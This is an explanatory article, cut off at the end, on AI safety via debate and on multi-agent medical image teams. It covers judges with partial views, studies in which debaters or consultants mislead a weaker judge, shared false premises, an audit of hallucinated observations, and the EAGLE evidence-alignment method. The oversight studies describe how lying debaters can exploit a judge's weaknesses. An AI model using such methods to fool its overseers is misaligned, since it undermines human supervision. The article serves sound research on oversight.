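This arrangement comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems argue before a human judge, with only one able to win. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a judge can learn from the debate without being able to answer the question alone. Hiding an image from the judge is a simple way to test this because it guarantees that the debaters know more than the judge does.

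### Three kinds of judge

A judge may see the whole image, only the parts that the debaters reveal, or no image at all.

In *iMAD*, the judge receives the image, the question and the full transcript in each round, and rates how accurate the answers are and how well the debaters justify them. Such a judge could look at the white rectangle in the pathology photograph and reject the "surgical clamp". But it is also a vision-language model, and it reads the debaters' descriptions together with the image, so it can make the same mistakes as an agent in round 2.

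An early test of this design did not show a clear benefit. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included 128 college-level questions with images from the benchmark MMMU, each reduced to two answer options. The judge and both debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and all of them saw the image. The judge's accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from when it answered directly (p = 0.11). It did significantly worse in "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. The same model filled every role, so the judge had no weakness in perception that the debaters could make up for.

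A judge that has the image may still use it poorly. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested model judges on figurative and literal sentences, first without an image and then with one that matched the sentence. If the image had no influence, about half of the changed labels should have moved toward the meaning it depicted. The share was above half for only one judge, at 60%, and below 40% for six. The image changed the judges' labels, but mostly in the wrong direction. The test did not involve debate, so it is only indirect evidence about how debate judges use images.

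A judge with a partial view can check what the debaters reveal but depends on them to reveal the right part. A text-only judge can check only whether the descriptions are plausible and consistent. A synthesizer in a clinical team is limited to the same checks if it receives the other members' reports without the scan.

### A debate with four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested a judge with a partial view on MNIST, a collection of small white-on-black pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the picture, but the judge did not. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted these pixels better.

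The judge was a small image classifier that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognize digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. The debaters were search programs that simulated thousands of continuations before each move and checked how the judge would respond, so they played almost optimally for that judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
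|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. In the last column, the liar had to defend one digit throughout. The researchers ran the game with each of the nine possible lies and counted a success only if the honest debater beat them all. Even so, making the liar commit to one digit accounted for 25.5 of the 37 points gained with four pixels, because a liar who can change the story as the evidence comes in is much harder to beat.

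The pixels themselves are trustworthy because of how they reach the judge. A debater sends a pair

$$(x, I(x))$$

where $x$ is a position in the picture and $I(x)$ is the brightness there. The debater chooses $x$, but the program reads $I(x)$ from the picture. With a verbal description, the debater chooses the whole message, and "surgical clamp" is as easy to write as "specimen label". Irving and colleagues consider this condition essential. Their example is a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed.

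A debater can mislead the judge even with true pixels, by picking ones that suggest the wrong digit. Most successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, debaters could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers suspect these lies worked because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke. An invented object in a photograph poses the same difficulty, because to refute it, a debater must be able to show the judge where the object is supposed to be.

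### How much the opponent contributes

The digit experiment compares pixels chosen by players who see the picture with pixels chosen at random. The gain could therefore come from having an informed player select the evidence, even without an opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later version of the experiment, addresses this by adding a lone consultant who picks all the evidence. The judge sees four of the 36 cells in each picture, and the pictures show digits, clothing and everyday objects.

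A powerful consultant often found cells that made a judge trained only on random cells accept a wrong answer. The same player committed to the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often when it faced an opponent. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over all possible choices of cells, which needs no debaters. The opponent seems to have mainly kept the first player from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

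Debate's advantage disappeared once the judge had learned from the game itself. A judge that also saw the claimed digits reached 94.4% with a consultant and at most 94.1% with debate. These judges are tiny networks and the debaters exchange no arguments, so the result may not carry over to debates in language. But it makes the jump from 59.4% to 88.9% weak evidence that having an opponent helps.

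Irving and colleagues also designed a game with words. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a human judge who cannot see the photograph. They can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each can reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the color of one particular pixel, and Alice reveals it.

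Revealing one pixel can be enough because Bob can choose which one, and this discourages Alice from lying about any of them. If she lies about a pixel's color, Bob can expose her by revealing it, so by not doing so he concedes that she is right. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal play, though they left formal experiments to others. The reasoning assumes that Bob sees the picture correctly. If he shares Alice's mistake, he believes her and doesn't reveal the pixel, and the judge wrongly takes this as confirmation.

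### Debate before a judge without the image

In text debates, checked quotations can play the role of the revealed pixel. In some of the tasks used by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and software checked that their quotations appeared in it. All but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with neither a debate nor the article, but judges did best when they read the article themselves.

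Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, removed this safeguard. Their judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and it received no part of the image. The debaters were four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. The questions came from MME, MMMU and MathVista.

The procedure starts by letting two models answer separately. If they agree, there is no debate. If they disagree, each describes the image in detail and defends its own answer over two rounds. The judge then follows these steps:

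1. It lists the premises in each debater's argument.
2. It rates each premise from 1 to 3 for relevance, for acceptability (whether it makes sense) and for credibility (whether it is detailed).
3. It keeps the premises with the top rating on all three and checks whether they contradict the same debater's description of the image.
4. It chooses an answer on the basis of the premises that remain. In multiple-choice questions, it can reject both debaters' answers.

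The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions only.

| Model | Its own answers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

If the judge had picked between the two debaters at random, it would have scored roughly 42%, the average of the first column. It did much better, so the transcripts and descriptions evidently helped. But the large gain in Molmo-7B-O's row is partly due to its opponents, which were more often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's row is a stricter test, and there debate beat the model's own answers by 5.5 points but consultancy by only 0.6. Adhikari and Lapata also report that accuracy fell when one debater was far better than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME.

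The judge may also have contributed its own knowledge. It was more than four times the size of the debaters and specialized in reasoning, so its only disadvantage was lacking the image. The main results do not show how accurate it would have been given the question alone, or the question and the two descriptions without any argument. Those comparisons are needed to measure what the debate added, because Asadi and colleagues found that models can answer many benchmark questions without the image.

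The clearest sign that opposition helped is how often each model persuaded the judge. As consultants, all the models except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. In debate, their success roughly matched their accuracy.

However, none of the judge's criteria involves checking a premise against the image. A debater that mistakes a specimen label for a clamp will probably mention the clamp in its description too, so its argument and description will match. A clamp is also plausible in a medical photograph, and describing it in detail would raise the credibility rating. Conversely, the judge may reject a correct description of a strange scene because it does not fit common sense. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge.

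Such errors could outlast the debate by entering training data. Adhikari and Lapata trained vision-language models on the judge's explanations without checking its verdicts against the reference answers. Average accuracy on a benchmark left out of the training rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. But about four in ten of the judge's verdicts were wrong, so some of the explanations probably contained false descriptions. The models could still have learned to produce more of these descriptions even though their accuracy rose.

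### When neither side disputes a false premise

Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage when two sides dispute it. On text tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that every debater model was more persuasive when it had to defend the correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single consultant did not help them.

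The advantage is modest, since guessing between two statements would give 50%, and it is less reliable with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. More importantly, in both studies one debater had to argue for the correct answer, so the false one was always opposed. Without that assignment, two models that misread the same object may both defend the false answer.

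If the shared misreading leads both models to the same answer, Adhikari and Lapata's procedure never calls the judge. Their accuracy figures cover only disputed questions, so they exclude these cases. In the pilot by Wang and colleagues, a judge called only for disputes would never have seen the 34 questions on which all three models agreed on a wrong answer. Even if it had settled every dispute correctly, the group would have been right on only 266 of the 300 questions, or 88.7%.

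Under one rule in the pixel experiments of *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the second debater could choose the same digit as the first. When both chose the same digit, neither could gain anything from the evidence, so they had no reason to reveal informative cells. The judge, which did not see their claims in this version, was right about 58% of the time, slightly less than with random cells. The first debater had usually named the correct digit, so agreement did little harm to the answer, but it left the judge with little evidence to check it against.

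Two debaters can also share a false premise and still disagree about the answer. Both might describe a clamp, for example, and argue only about which part of the body the surgeon is operating on. A text-only judge may then treat the second description as confirmation of the first. Suppose the judge initially considers a clamp and a label equally likely, and knows that a debater writes "clamp" for 90% of clamps and 20% of labels. After one description that mentions a clamp, the probability of a clamp is

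$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

If the judge treats the two descriptions as independent, the second raises this to

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 95\%$$

But if the debaters always misread the same objects, the second description adds no information, so the right figure is still 82%. The judge finds the false premise more convincing because both sides accept it.

A debater will challenge such a premise only if it notices the error and can gain by pointing it out. Because one side must lose, a debater has reason to challenge a premise that favors its opponent, but not when both arguments rely on the clamp. A debater that has also misread the image as showing a clamp will find no error to refute. Irving and colleagues' claim is about lies, so it doesn't cover a misreading that both debaters share.

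A false premise may even be more persuasive when the debater believes it. Kenton and colleagues note that developers train their models to be honest, which could handicap a debater that has to defend a wrong answer. A debater that believes its misreading would not have this handicap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already held. Those debates were about subjective questions, so the effect remains untested for visual errors.

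Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. If both debaters misread the image in the same way, it would matter who chooses the part the judge sees. Two debaters who both believe there is a clamp have no reason to reveal the white rectangle, so the judge would have to be able to ask for it.

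## How often this happens in medical image questions

The case in which an agent mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp is one of 14,400 in the MedAgentAudit study. Zhu and colleagues ran six team designs on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with four models each for image and text questions (6 × 6 × 4 × 100 = 14,400). Half of the cases use image questions from PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and half use text questions from MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), PubMedQA (research abstracts) and MedXpertQA (advanced clinical exams). GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash answered both types. GLM-4.6V and Qwen-3VL answered only the image questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3 only the text questions.

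The designs are again MAC, ReConcile, ColaCare, MedAgents, HealthcareAgent and MDAgents. MDAgents sends only the harder cases to a team, and it gave 91% of the image questions to a single agent. Single-agent cases have no teamwork to audit, so they are left out, along with 30 cases that a content filter blocked. This leaves 12,451 cases.

To decide which failures to look for, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the errors in 720 logs, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten kinds of failure. Two experts then read 360 other logs and found no new kinds. The automated auditor, which runs on Gemini-3-Flash, read every run at fixed steps without interfering.

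The table pools the published counts for the three datasets of each type. A case counts once if the auditor flagged the failure at any step. For the last column, three clinicians judged 20 flagged steps for each failure and decided by majority.

| Failure | Text cases | Image cases | Flags that clinicians confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 5.1% | 28.8% | 13 of 20 |
| Modality neglect | 1.9% | 7.4% | 17 of 20 |
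| Roles that do not fit the case | 15.1% | 31.9% | 19 of 20 |
| No specialist reasoning | 46.3% | 39.0% | 12 of 20 |
| Repetition of initial views | 98.7% | 98.1% | 17 of 20 |
| Unresolved conflict | 7.5% | 11.2% | 14 of 20 |
| Correct minority suppressed | 4.6% | 5.7% | 14 of 20 |
| Authority bias | 13.9% | 44.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Contradictory reasons ignored | 5.5% | 5.5% | 17 of 20 |
| Self-contradiction between rounds | 14.7% | 22.8% | 16 of 20 |

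Images make the biggest difference at the start, when agents describe the case, and at the end, when their views are merged. Most of the failures in between are about as common in text-only questions.

### The first reading of the image

Unsupported observations affected 16.63% of cases in the study overall, but the rate was much higher for images than for text. It was highest on the image datasets VQA-RAD (36.14%), PathVQA (27.17%) and SLAKE (23.02%), while no text dataset exceeded 8.2%. The use of different models for text and images does not fully explain the gap, because the rate also rose when the same model was used for both, from 1.1% on text to 15.1% on images for GPT-5.2 and from 1.6% to 8.4% for Gemini-3-Flash.

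The next table shows how the models compare on the image questions.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Average accuracy of the six teams | Cases with an unsupported observation | Cases with modality neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.7% | 82.8% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.1% | 79.3% | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-3VL | 68.3% | 71.1% | 58.1% | 12.9% |

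Teams running on GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6V were almost equally accurate, but the auditor flagged unsupported observations more than twice as often in the GLM-4.6V teams.

Modality neglect affected 16.26% of cases in PathVQA, compared with 3.82% in VQA-RAD and 1.84% in SLAKE. The questions themselves may explain some of this. PathVQA draws on textbooks, and Zhu and colleagues give the sample question of which positively charged parts allow negatively charged DNA to be packed tightly. A student could answer "the histone subunits" without looking at a slide. The audit left out open questions like this one, but closed questions from the same textbooks may have the same weakness. The auditor also flagged neglect in 5.7% of MedQA cases, which have no images, so the category evidently covers other ways of ignoring the input.

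### Copies that misread the same images

Team design had little effect on how often a single analysis contained an unsupported observation. Across text and images together, the rate was between 9.7% and 11.1% in every design except MDAgents, where it was 6.7%. The rates per case differed more, from 10.9% for HealthcareAgent to 21.1% for MAC, probably because a larger team has more chances to introduce a false observation. HealthcareAgent produces one analysis per case, while MAC produces four in every round.

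This would do little harm if the other agents saw the image correctly. ReConcile allows a test, because its three agents analyze the image in parallel before they read one another. With Qwen-3VL, the auditor flagged 40.6% of these analyses. If the three agents made their errors independently, at least one would have been wrong in

$$1 - (1 - 0.406)^3 \approx 79\%$$

of cases. The actual share was 60.7%, so the errors were bunched together in fewer cases. In an affected case, the auditor flagged two of the three agents on average. GLM-4.6V shows the same pattern, with 38% of cases affected when independence would predict 53%.

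Copies of one model therefore tend to misread the same images before any of them has read a peer's message, so an agent with a false reading will often have peers who also misread the image. The counts do not show whether the copies made the same false statement.

### Specialists without the specialty

MedAgents and MDAgents recruit specialists to suit each case. On PathVQA, the auditor judged the recruited roles unsuitable in 78.69% of cases, compared with 7.43% on VQA-RAD and 2.46% on SLAKE. For a slide showing squamous metaplasia of the cervix, a change in the type of cells lining it, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. ColaCare, whose specialties are fixed in advance, had unsuitable roles in 94% of PathVQA cases. The clinicians confirmed 19 of 20 flags for this failure, more than for any other failure.

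It is less clear how much the missing pathologist matters. In these teams, a role is an instruction to the same model, so recruiting a "pathologist" does not add a model trained on more slides. On PathVQA, the two designs with general agents, MAC and ReConcile, scored 75.2% and 74.2%, while ColaCare scored 72.7% and MedAgents 72.2%. This is the order one would expect if unsuitable roles did harm, but the largest gap is 12 answers out of 395, and the designs differ in other ways.

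Models given a suitable specialist title do not always reason like specialists. The auditor found specialist reasoning missing in 39% of image cases, and in 91% of HealthcareAgent's cases across both input types. These figures are among the least reliable in the study, because clinicians confirmed only 12 of the 20 flags they checked.

### What the discussion adds

Agents repeated initial views in 98.42% of the cases in which the auditor looked for repetition. A case counts if repetition occurs at any step, so this share is higher than the rate per step, which was 86.9% across all designs. In HealthcareAgent, which has three reviews per case, the auditor flagged 69.7% of the individual reviews. If the reviews were independent, a rate of about 70% would produce at least one repetition in $1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\%$ of cases. The actual share was 95.7%.

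Repetition is also harmless when the initial view is right, as it usually was on SLAKE. Many of these questions ask for one fact, such as whether a scan contains the liver, so a second agent has little to add. The rate was just as high in text cases, so it is not specific to images.

Still, a step rate of 86.9% undermines the idea that each further agent adds a fresh check. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a useful review, from a text question about placing breathing tubes in a helicopter. The reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes that went into the esophagus. The equivalent for an image would be a reviewer that re-examines the white rectangle to identify it.

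The auditor found unresolved contradictions between agents in 11.2% of image cases overall and in 12.0% of those from VQA-RAD.

### How the team settles on an answer

Authority bias means that the agent making the decision accepts a conclusion because of who states it, or because it is long and full of jargon, without checking it against the case. The auditor flagged it in 44.60% of PathVQA cases, 47.55% of VQA-RAD cases and 41.25% of SLAKE cases. The rates on text were 8% to 9% for MedQA and PubMedQA and 24.85% for MedXpertQA. The gap again appears within a single model, as GPT-5.2's rate was 3.1% on text and 22.6% on images.

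In one case, a team discussed a CT scan of the pelvis. Two specialists kept answer A in the second round, but the synthesizer followed the agent labeled "Radiology" and chose B. All three agents were the same model, so the radiology agent lacked the extra training that would make it reasonable to defer to a radiologist in a hospital.

Agents' titles can't fully explain authority bias. MAC's agents have no special roles, yet the auditor flagged authority bias in 39% of its image cases. The rate was 75% for MedAgents, 53% for ColaCare and 12% for HealthcareAgent. The label probably covers many cases in which the agent in charge trusted what it read instead of checking the image, which has the same effect on the spread of a false premise as deferring to a title.

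Suppression of a correct minority was much rarer, occurring in 5.11% of all cases and 7.42% of VQA-RAD cases. In one VQA-RAD case, an agent with a radiology role noticed that the ventricles of the brain were enlarged, but two others read them as normal and the synthesizer kept the majority's answer. In another case, the synthesizer sided with the radiologist against two colleagues. Both times, the auditor objected that the image had not settled the disagreement.

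The 5.11% includes cases with no correct minority to suppress, so it doesn't measure how often a lone correct agent loses. ColaCare, HealthcareAgent, MAC and MedAgents together gave 1,061 wrong answers to image questions, and the auditor flagged suppression in 270 of their image cases. Even if all 270 ended in a wrong answer, they would account for only about a quarter of the errors. In most of the other errors, probably no agent had the right answer. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that collective delusion was the most common reason for a failed debate. A rule that protects minorities would not prevent most of these errors.

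### Whether the teams were more accurate

The table shows accuracy on the image questions, averaged over the four models.

| System | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | All image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 76.2% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| MAC | 75.2% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| MDAgents | 73.9% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 79.6% |
| ColaCare | 72.7% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 78.7% |
| ReConcile | 74.2% | 72.5% | 89.0% | 78.6% |
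| MedAgents | 72.2% | 70.8% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| HealthcareAgent | 72.4% | 68.3% | 85.8% | 75.5% |

The teams averaged 78.2%, slightly less than one model working alone. They did better than the single model in 30 of the 72 combinations of design, model and image dataset, worse in 35 and equally well in 7. On PathVQA, no design beat the single model on average.

The two best designs also did the least reviewing. MDAgents mostly answered with a single agent, and MAC's supervisor settled 91% of image cases after one set of analyses. The other four designs always add a round of review or discussion. MedAgents, which had by far the highest rate of authority bias, did worse than a single model. But each model answered the same set of only 300 image questions, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

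Some of the larger differences may partly reflect chance. On VQA-RAD, all six Gemini-3-Flash teams beat that model's solo score of 69%, while five of the six GLM-4.6V teams fell short of that model's 82%. The two models' teams were equally accurate, at about 75%. One run on 100 questions has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so an unlucky solo run by Gemini-3-Flash and a lucky one by GLM-4.6V could explain much of both results. All six comparisons for each model use the same solo score, so an unusually low or high score would affect all of them.

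The single model was also at a disadvantage because it answered each question once, while the teams made several calls. *MedAgentBoard* (2025), an earlier benchmark with the same first author, also includes self-consistency, which gives the single model several attempts. That comparison is fairer, and a team that only matches one call would probably do worse against self-consistency.

### How far to trust the auditor

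Only 65% of the checked flags for unsupported observations were correct. Multiplying by that share would reduce the headline figure from 16.63% to 10.8%, and the rate for image cases from 28.8% to 18.7%. This reduction is somewhat too large, because a flagged case has 1.9 flags on average and counts if even one of them is correct.

The auditor also misses errors. Among 20 analyses that it had not flagged, the clinicians found two with an unsupported observation. If that rate of 10% holds for all unflagged analyses, the misses outweigh the false alarms. The auditor flagged a share $f = 0.104$ of all analyses, so the corrected rate per analysis is

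$$0.65 f + 0.10\,(1 - f) = 0.068 + 0.090 \approx 15.7\%$$

which is higher than the 10.4% that the auditor reported.

Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.743 for the auditor on this failure, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of real errors it catches. They put the share of errors caught at 87% (13 of 15), but they checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged analyses, whereas about nine out of ten in the audit were unflagged. At the actual proportions, the same results imply that the auditor catches only $0.068 / 0.157 \approx 43\%$ of the errors.

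These corrections are imprecise because they rest on samples of 20. The true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and the share of errors among unflagged analyses from 3% to 30%. The check also mixed text and images, and the auditor may be less reliable on images. The clinicians sometimes disagreed, especially about authority bias and minority suppression, where their agreement beyond chance was about half of the maximum. The second decimal place in 16.63% is therefore meaningless, but it is still safe to say that unsupported observations are common in image cases and much more common there than in text.

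Comparisons between models have a further problem, because the auditor runs on Gemini-3-Flash, one of the four models it audited. If Gemini-3-Flash mistakes a label for a clamp in a debate, it may make the same mistake as the auditor and accept the false description. Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest rate of unsupported observations, and on PathVQA and SLAKE it was also the most accurate model in teams. On VQA-RAD, however, its teams were no more accurate than GLM-4.6V's, yet the auditor flagged only 14.5% of its cases, compared with 43.5% of GLM-4.6V's. Either GLM-4.6V reached its answers with far more false descriptions, or the auditor accepted more of the false descriptions that came from Gemini-3-Flash. Repeating the audit with a different model could show which explanation is right.

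### Whether errors grow from round to round

In image cases, the share of analyses with an unsupported observation rose from 18.4% in the first round to 28.8% in the second and 29.5% in the third. Authority bias rose more steeply across both types of input, from 35.30% of syntheses in the first round to 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. Zhu and colleagues read such increases as a sign that errors build up during discussion.

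Most cases don't reach the later rounds. There were 4,802 syntheses in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third, and the cases that continue are mainly those in which the agents disagree. On image questions, unresolved conflicts appeared in 5% of first-round reviews, 49% of second-round analyses and 77% of third-round analyses. This increase reflects which cases continue, since a conflict is the usual reason for holding another round.

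Disputed images are presumably harder to read. Suppose that 80% of images are easy and the rest are hard, and that agents misread 14% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. The misreading rate in the first round is then 18.4%. If two thirds of the cases that reach the second round are hard, the rate there is 28.7%. These invented numbers reproduce the observed increase almost exactly, although no agent in the example influences another.

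Part of this selection is measurable. Qwen-3VL makes the most unsupported observations and also has more second-round analyses than the other models. If each model had kept its first-round rate, the change in the mix of models would by itself have raised the overall rate to 20.1%. The remaining 8.7 points could come from harder images, the influence of earlier messages, or both.

The auditor's method cannot distinguish between these explanations. To check for an unsupported observation, the auditor compares one agent's output with the original question and image, without the earlier dialogue. This check can show that an agent in round 2 described a clamp, but not whether the agent repeated a peer's error or misread the label independently.

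The study also did not test whether removing a false premise changes the answer. Such an experiment would take the temporal bone case, replace "surgical clamp" with "specimen label" in the first agent's message, and rerun the rest of the discussion several times, because the models' answers vary. As a control, it would also change a sentence that was true or irrelevant. If the team still chose B as often as before, the misreading was not the cause. Until someone does this for many cases, the audit is better evidence that false observations are present in many discussions than that they decide the outcome.

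### Other studies of medical teams

Independent results on accuracy are mixed. *UCAgents* (2025), which proposes a new team design, also tested DyLAN, an existing design that was not part of the audit. With GPT-4, an older model, DyLAN scored 41.3% on PathVQA. A single agent scored 58.6% when it reasoned step by step and 61.2% when it also voted over several attempts. On questions about chest X-rays, DyLAN scored 38.7%, close to the single agent's 36.2% with one attempt but well below its 51.7% with voting. Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune its rivals, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. The paper also reports that MDAgents, when running on the small model Qwen2.5VL-3B, classified almost every case as basic, much as in the audit.

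*Learning When to Collaborate* (2026) reports results more favorable to teams. Its table compares a single agent with "dense collaboration" on the three image datasets from the audit.

| Questions | SLAKE | PathVQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, single agent / team | 76.1% / 78.5% | 64.6% / 66.7% | 70.8% / 71.3% |
| Free-form, single agent / team | 75.4% / 75.7% | 44.3% / 51.2% | 62.6% / 64.5% |

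The team outscored the single agent in every comparison, though often by less than the variation between runs. Its largest gain on the first three datasets was 6.9 points, on free-form PathVQA questions, a format the audit left out. On a fourth dataset, PMC-VQA, it gained almost 15 points over a single-agent score of only 35.3%. These results contradict any general claim that teams do not help on medical images.

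The same paper also tested a version that called in other agents only when the first was uncertain. Averaged over all seven comparisons, it scored 65.3%, compared with 65.4% for dense collaboration, so most of the discussion seems to have been unnecessary. Training the agents raised the scores much further, to 87.0% on multiple-choice SLAKE questions. The proposed method needs only 1.17 model calls per question, while earlier methods need 5.51 to 17.92. Most questions therefore never reach a second agent, and the large gain probably comes more from the training than from collaboration.

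The accuracy figures in the two papers don't measure how often the agents described something that was not in the image. No independent group appears to have repeated the audit's count of unsupported observations, so those rates come from one research group and one auditor.

### Why medicine is a hard case

A medical question may depend on a slight finding, such as ventricles that are a little too wide, and even experts may disagree about it. An agent that misreads the finding can write a fluent paragraph that sounds like a real report. A false claim about whether a holiday photograph shows a dog is easier for anyone to reject.

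Specialists in a hospital consultation also bring different training and often different information. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that good decisions depend on bringing out what only one member knows. The teams in the audit had titles, reviews and a joint report, as a consultation would, but every agent ran on the same model and received the same question and image, so the teams had little of the variety that makes a consultation useful.

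Zhu and colleagues warn of false confirmation, in which a doctor accepts flawed reasoning because an AI system appears to support it. They cite earlier research on AI recommendations, including a 2024 paper by Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler. Their own study had no doctors using the teams' answers, so it did not measure whether a unanimous team is more persuasive than a single model. A unanimous team would naturally seem more persuasive. If three agents were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and erred independently, a unanimous answer would be wrong only 7% of the time. A doctor who assumes the errors are independent will trust the team too much if its members misread the same images.

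They advise clinicians to consider the observations before the conclusion. A doctor should compare each finding the agents report with the original image, and treat an answer that names no visible finding as an unverified hypothesis. If an early observation is false, the team should start again with the corrected facts, because more discussion would build on the same error. A later agent's agreement should count as a second opinion only if that agent has looked at the image again and contributed something new.

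They also want systems to show how the agents voted, what the dissenting agents argued, and whether any agent changed its answer between rounds. The doctor should have less confidence in an answer when the agents agree on it for incompatible reasons, or when it changes without new information.

Most of this advice is sensible even if the audit's rates are off by half, but it is demanding to follow. A radiologist can check whether the ventricles are enlarged, and may not need the team's answer after that. A general practitioner without a radiologist at hand has more use for the answer but is less able to notice when it describes something the scan does not show.

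## How to detect a false premise before the group agrees

After the agents finish, a doctor can compare their findings with the scan. Software could run some checks earlier, while the agents are still answering and revising. It can't look up what the image shows, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the agents point to the same part of the image.

Agents have evidence alignment when they rely on the same regions of an image and describe those regions compatibly. They can agree on an answer without it. For example, one agent may choose option B because of a white rectangle at the edge of a photograph, and another because of the shape of a bone. Agents with aligned evidence can still share a false premise, for example if both mistake the white rectangle for a surgical clamp.

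### What matching boxes add to matching answers

Wang and colleagues ran their pilot on 300 questions from MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that the widely used image encoder CLIP can hardly tell apart. Three different models answered each question independently and drew grounding boxes around the parts of the image they based their answers on. The researchers counted the evidence as aligned if the boxes of every pair of models overlapped enough. They did not compare the models' descriptions at this stage.

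| | Boxes match | Boxes do not match |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents agree | 92 of 107 right (86.0%) | 66 of 85 right (77.6%) |
| The agents disagree | No cases | 57 of 108 right by majority vote (52.8%) |

Unanimous answers were right 8.3 percentage points more often when the boxes matched. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.860 \times 0.140}{107} + \frac{0.776 \times 0.224}{85}} \approx 0.056$$

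or 5.6 points, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. Even a real gap would not prove that alignment makes answers more reliable. A question about one obvious object is easy to answer and also leads every agent to draw the same box.

In the pilot, a system that flagged unanimous answers with mismatched boxes would have caught 19 of the 34 wrong unanimous answers (56%), but it would also have flagged 66 of the 158 right ones (42%). Matching boxes are therefore a weak sign of a correct answer, at least on these questions.

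### How EAGLE compares the evidence

EAGLE, which needs no training, uses this sign to determine when to continue a debate. It first makes the agents' boxes comparable. Asked where a cat is relative to some shoes, one agent might box only the cat and another only the shoes. To prevent this, a small language model, the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, classifies the evidence each question needs as a single object, several related objects, the whole scene or an exact detail such as a word or a number. The agents then receive matching instructions.

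Each agent then gives an answer, a rationale, a set of boxes $B_i$ and a visual claim $c_i$, which is one sentence about what the boxed regions show. To compare two boxes, EAGLE divides the area they share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(b, b') = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap b')}{\text{area}(b \cup b')}$$

Two boxes match if the ratio of their shared area to the total area they cover is above 0.4. Boxes of equal size can therefore be offset sideways by up to 43% of their width and still match. But a box inside one four times its size has a ratio of 0.25, so the two don't match even if both contain the object.

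An answer may rest on several regions, so EAGLE calculates what share of one agent's boxes have a match among another's:

$$\text{Cov}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{|B_i|} \sum_{b \in B_i} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{b' \in B_j} \text{IoU}(b, b') > 0.4\right]$$

The formula has no value for an agent that draws no boxes, although the instructions allow this when no particular region is decisive.

The same small language model also compares the visual claims. It receives the question and two claims, and it outputs $J = 1$ if they describe compatible evidence and $J = 0$ if they don't. It never receives the image, so it cannot tell whether either claim is true. Two agents are aligned if every box of each agent has a match and their claims are compatible:

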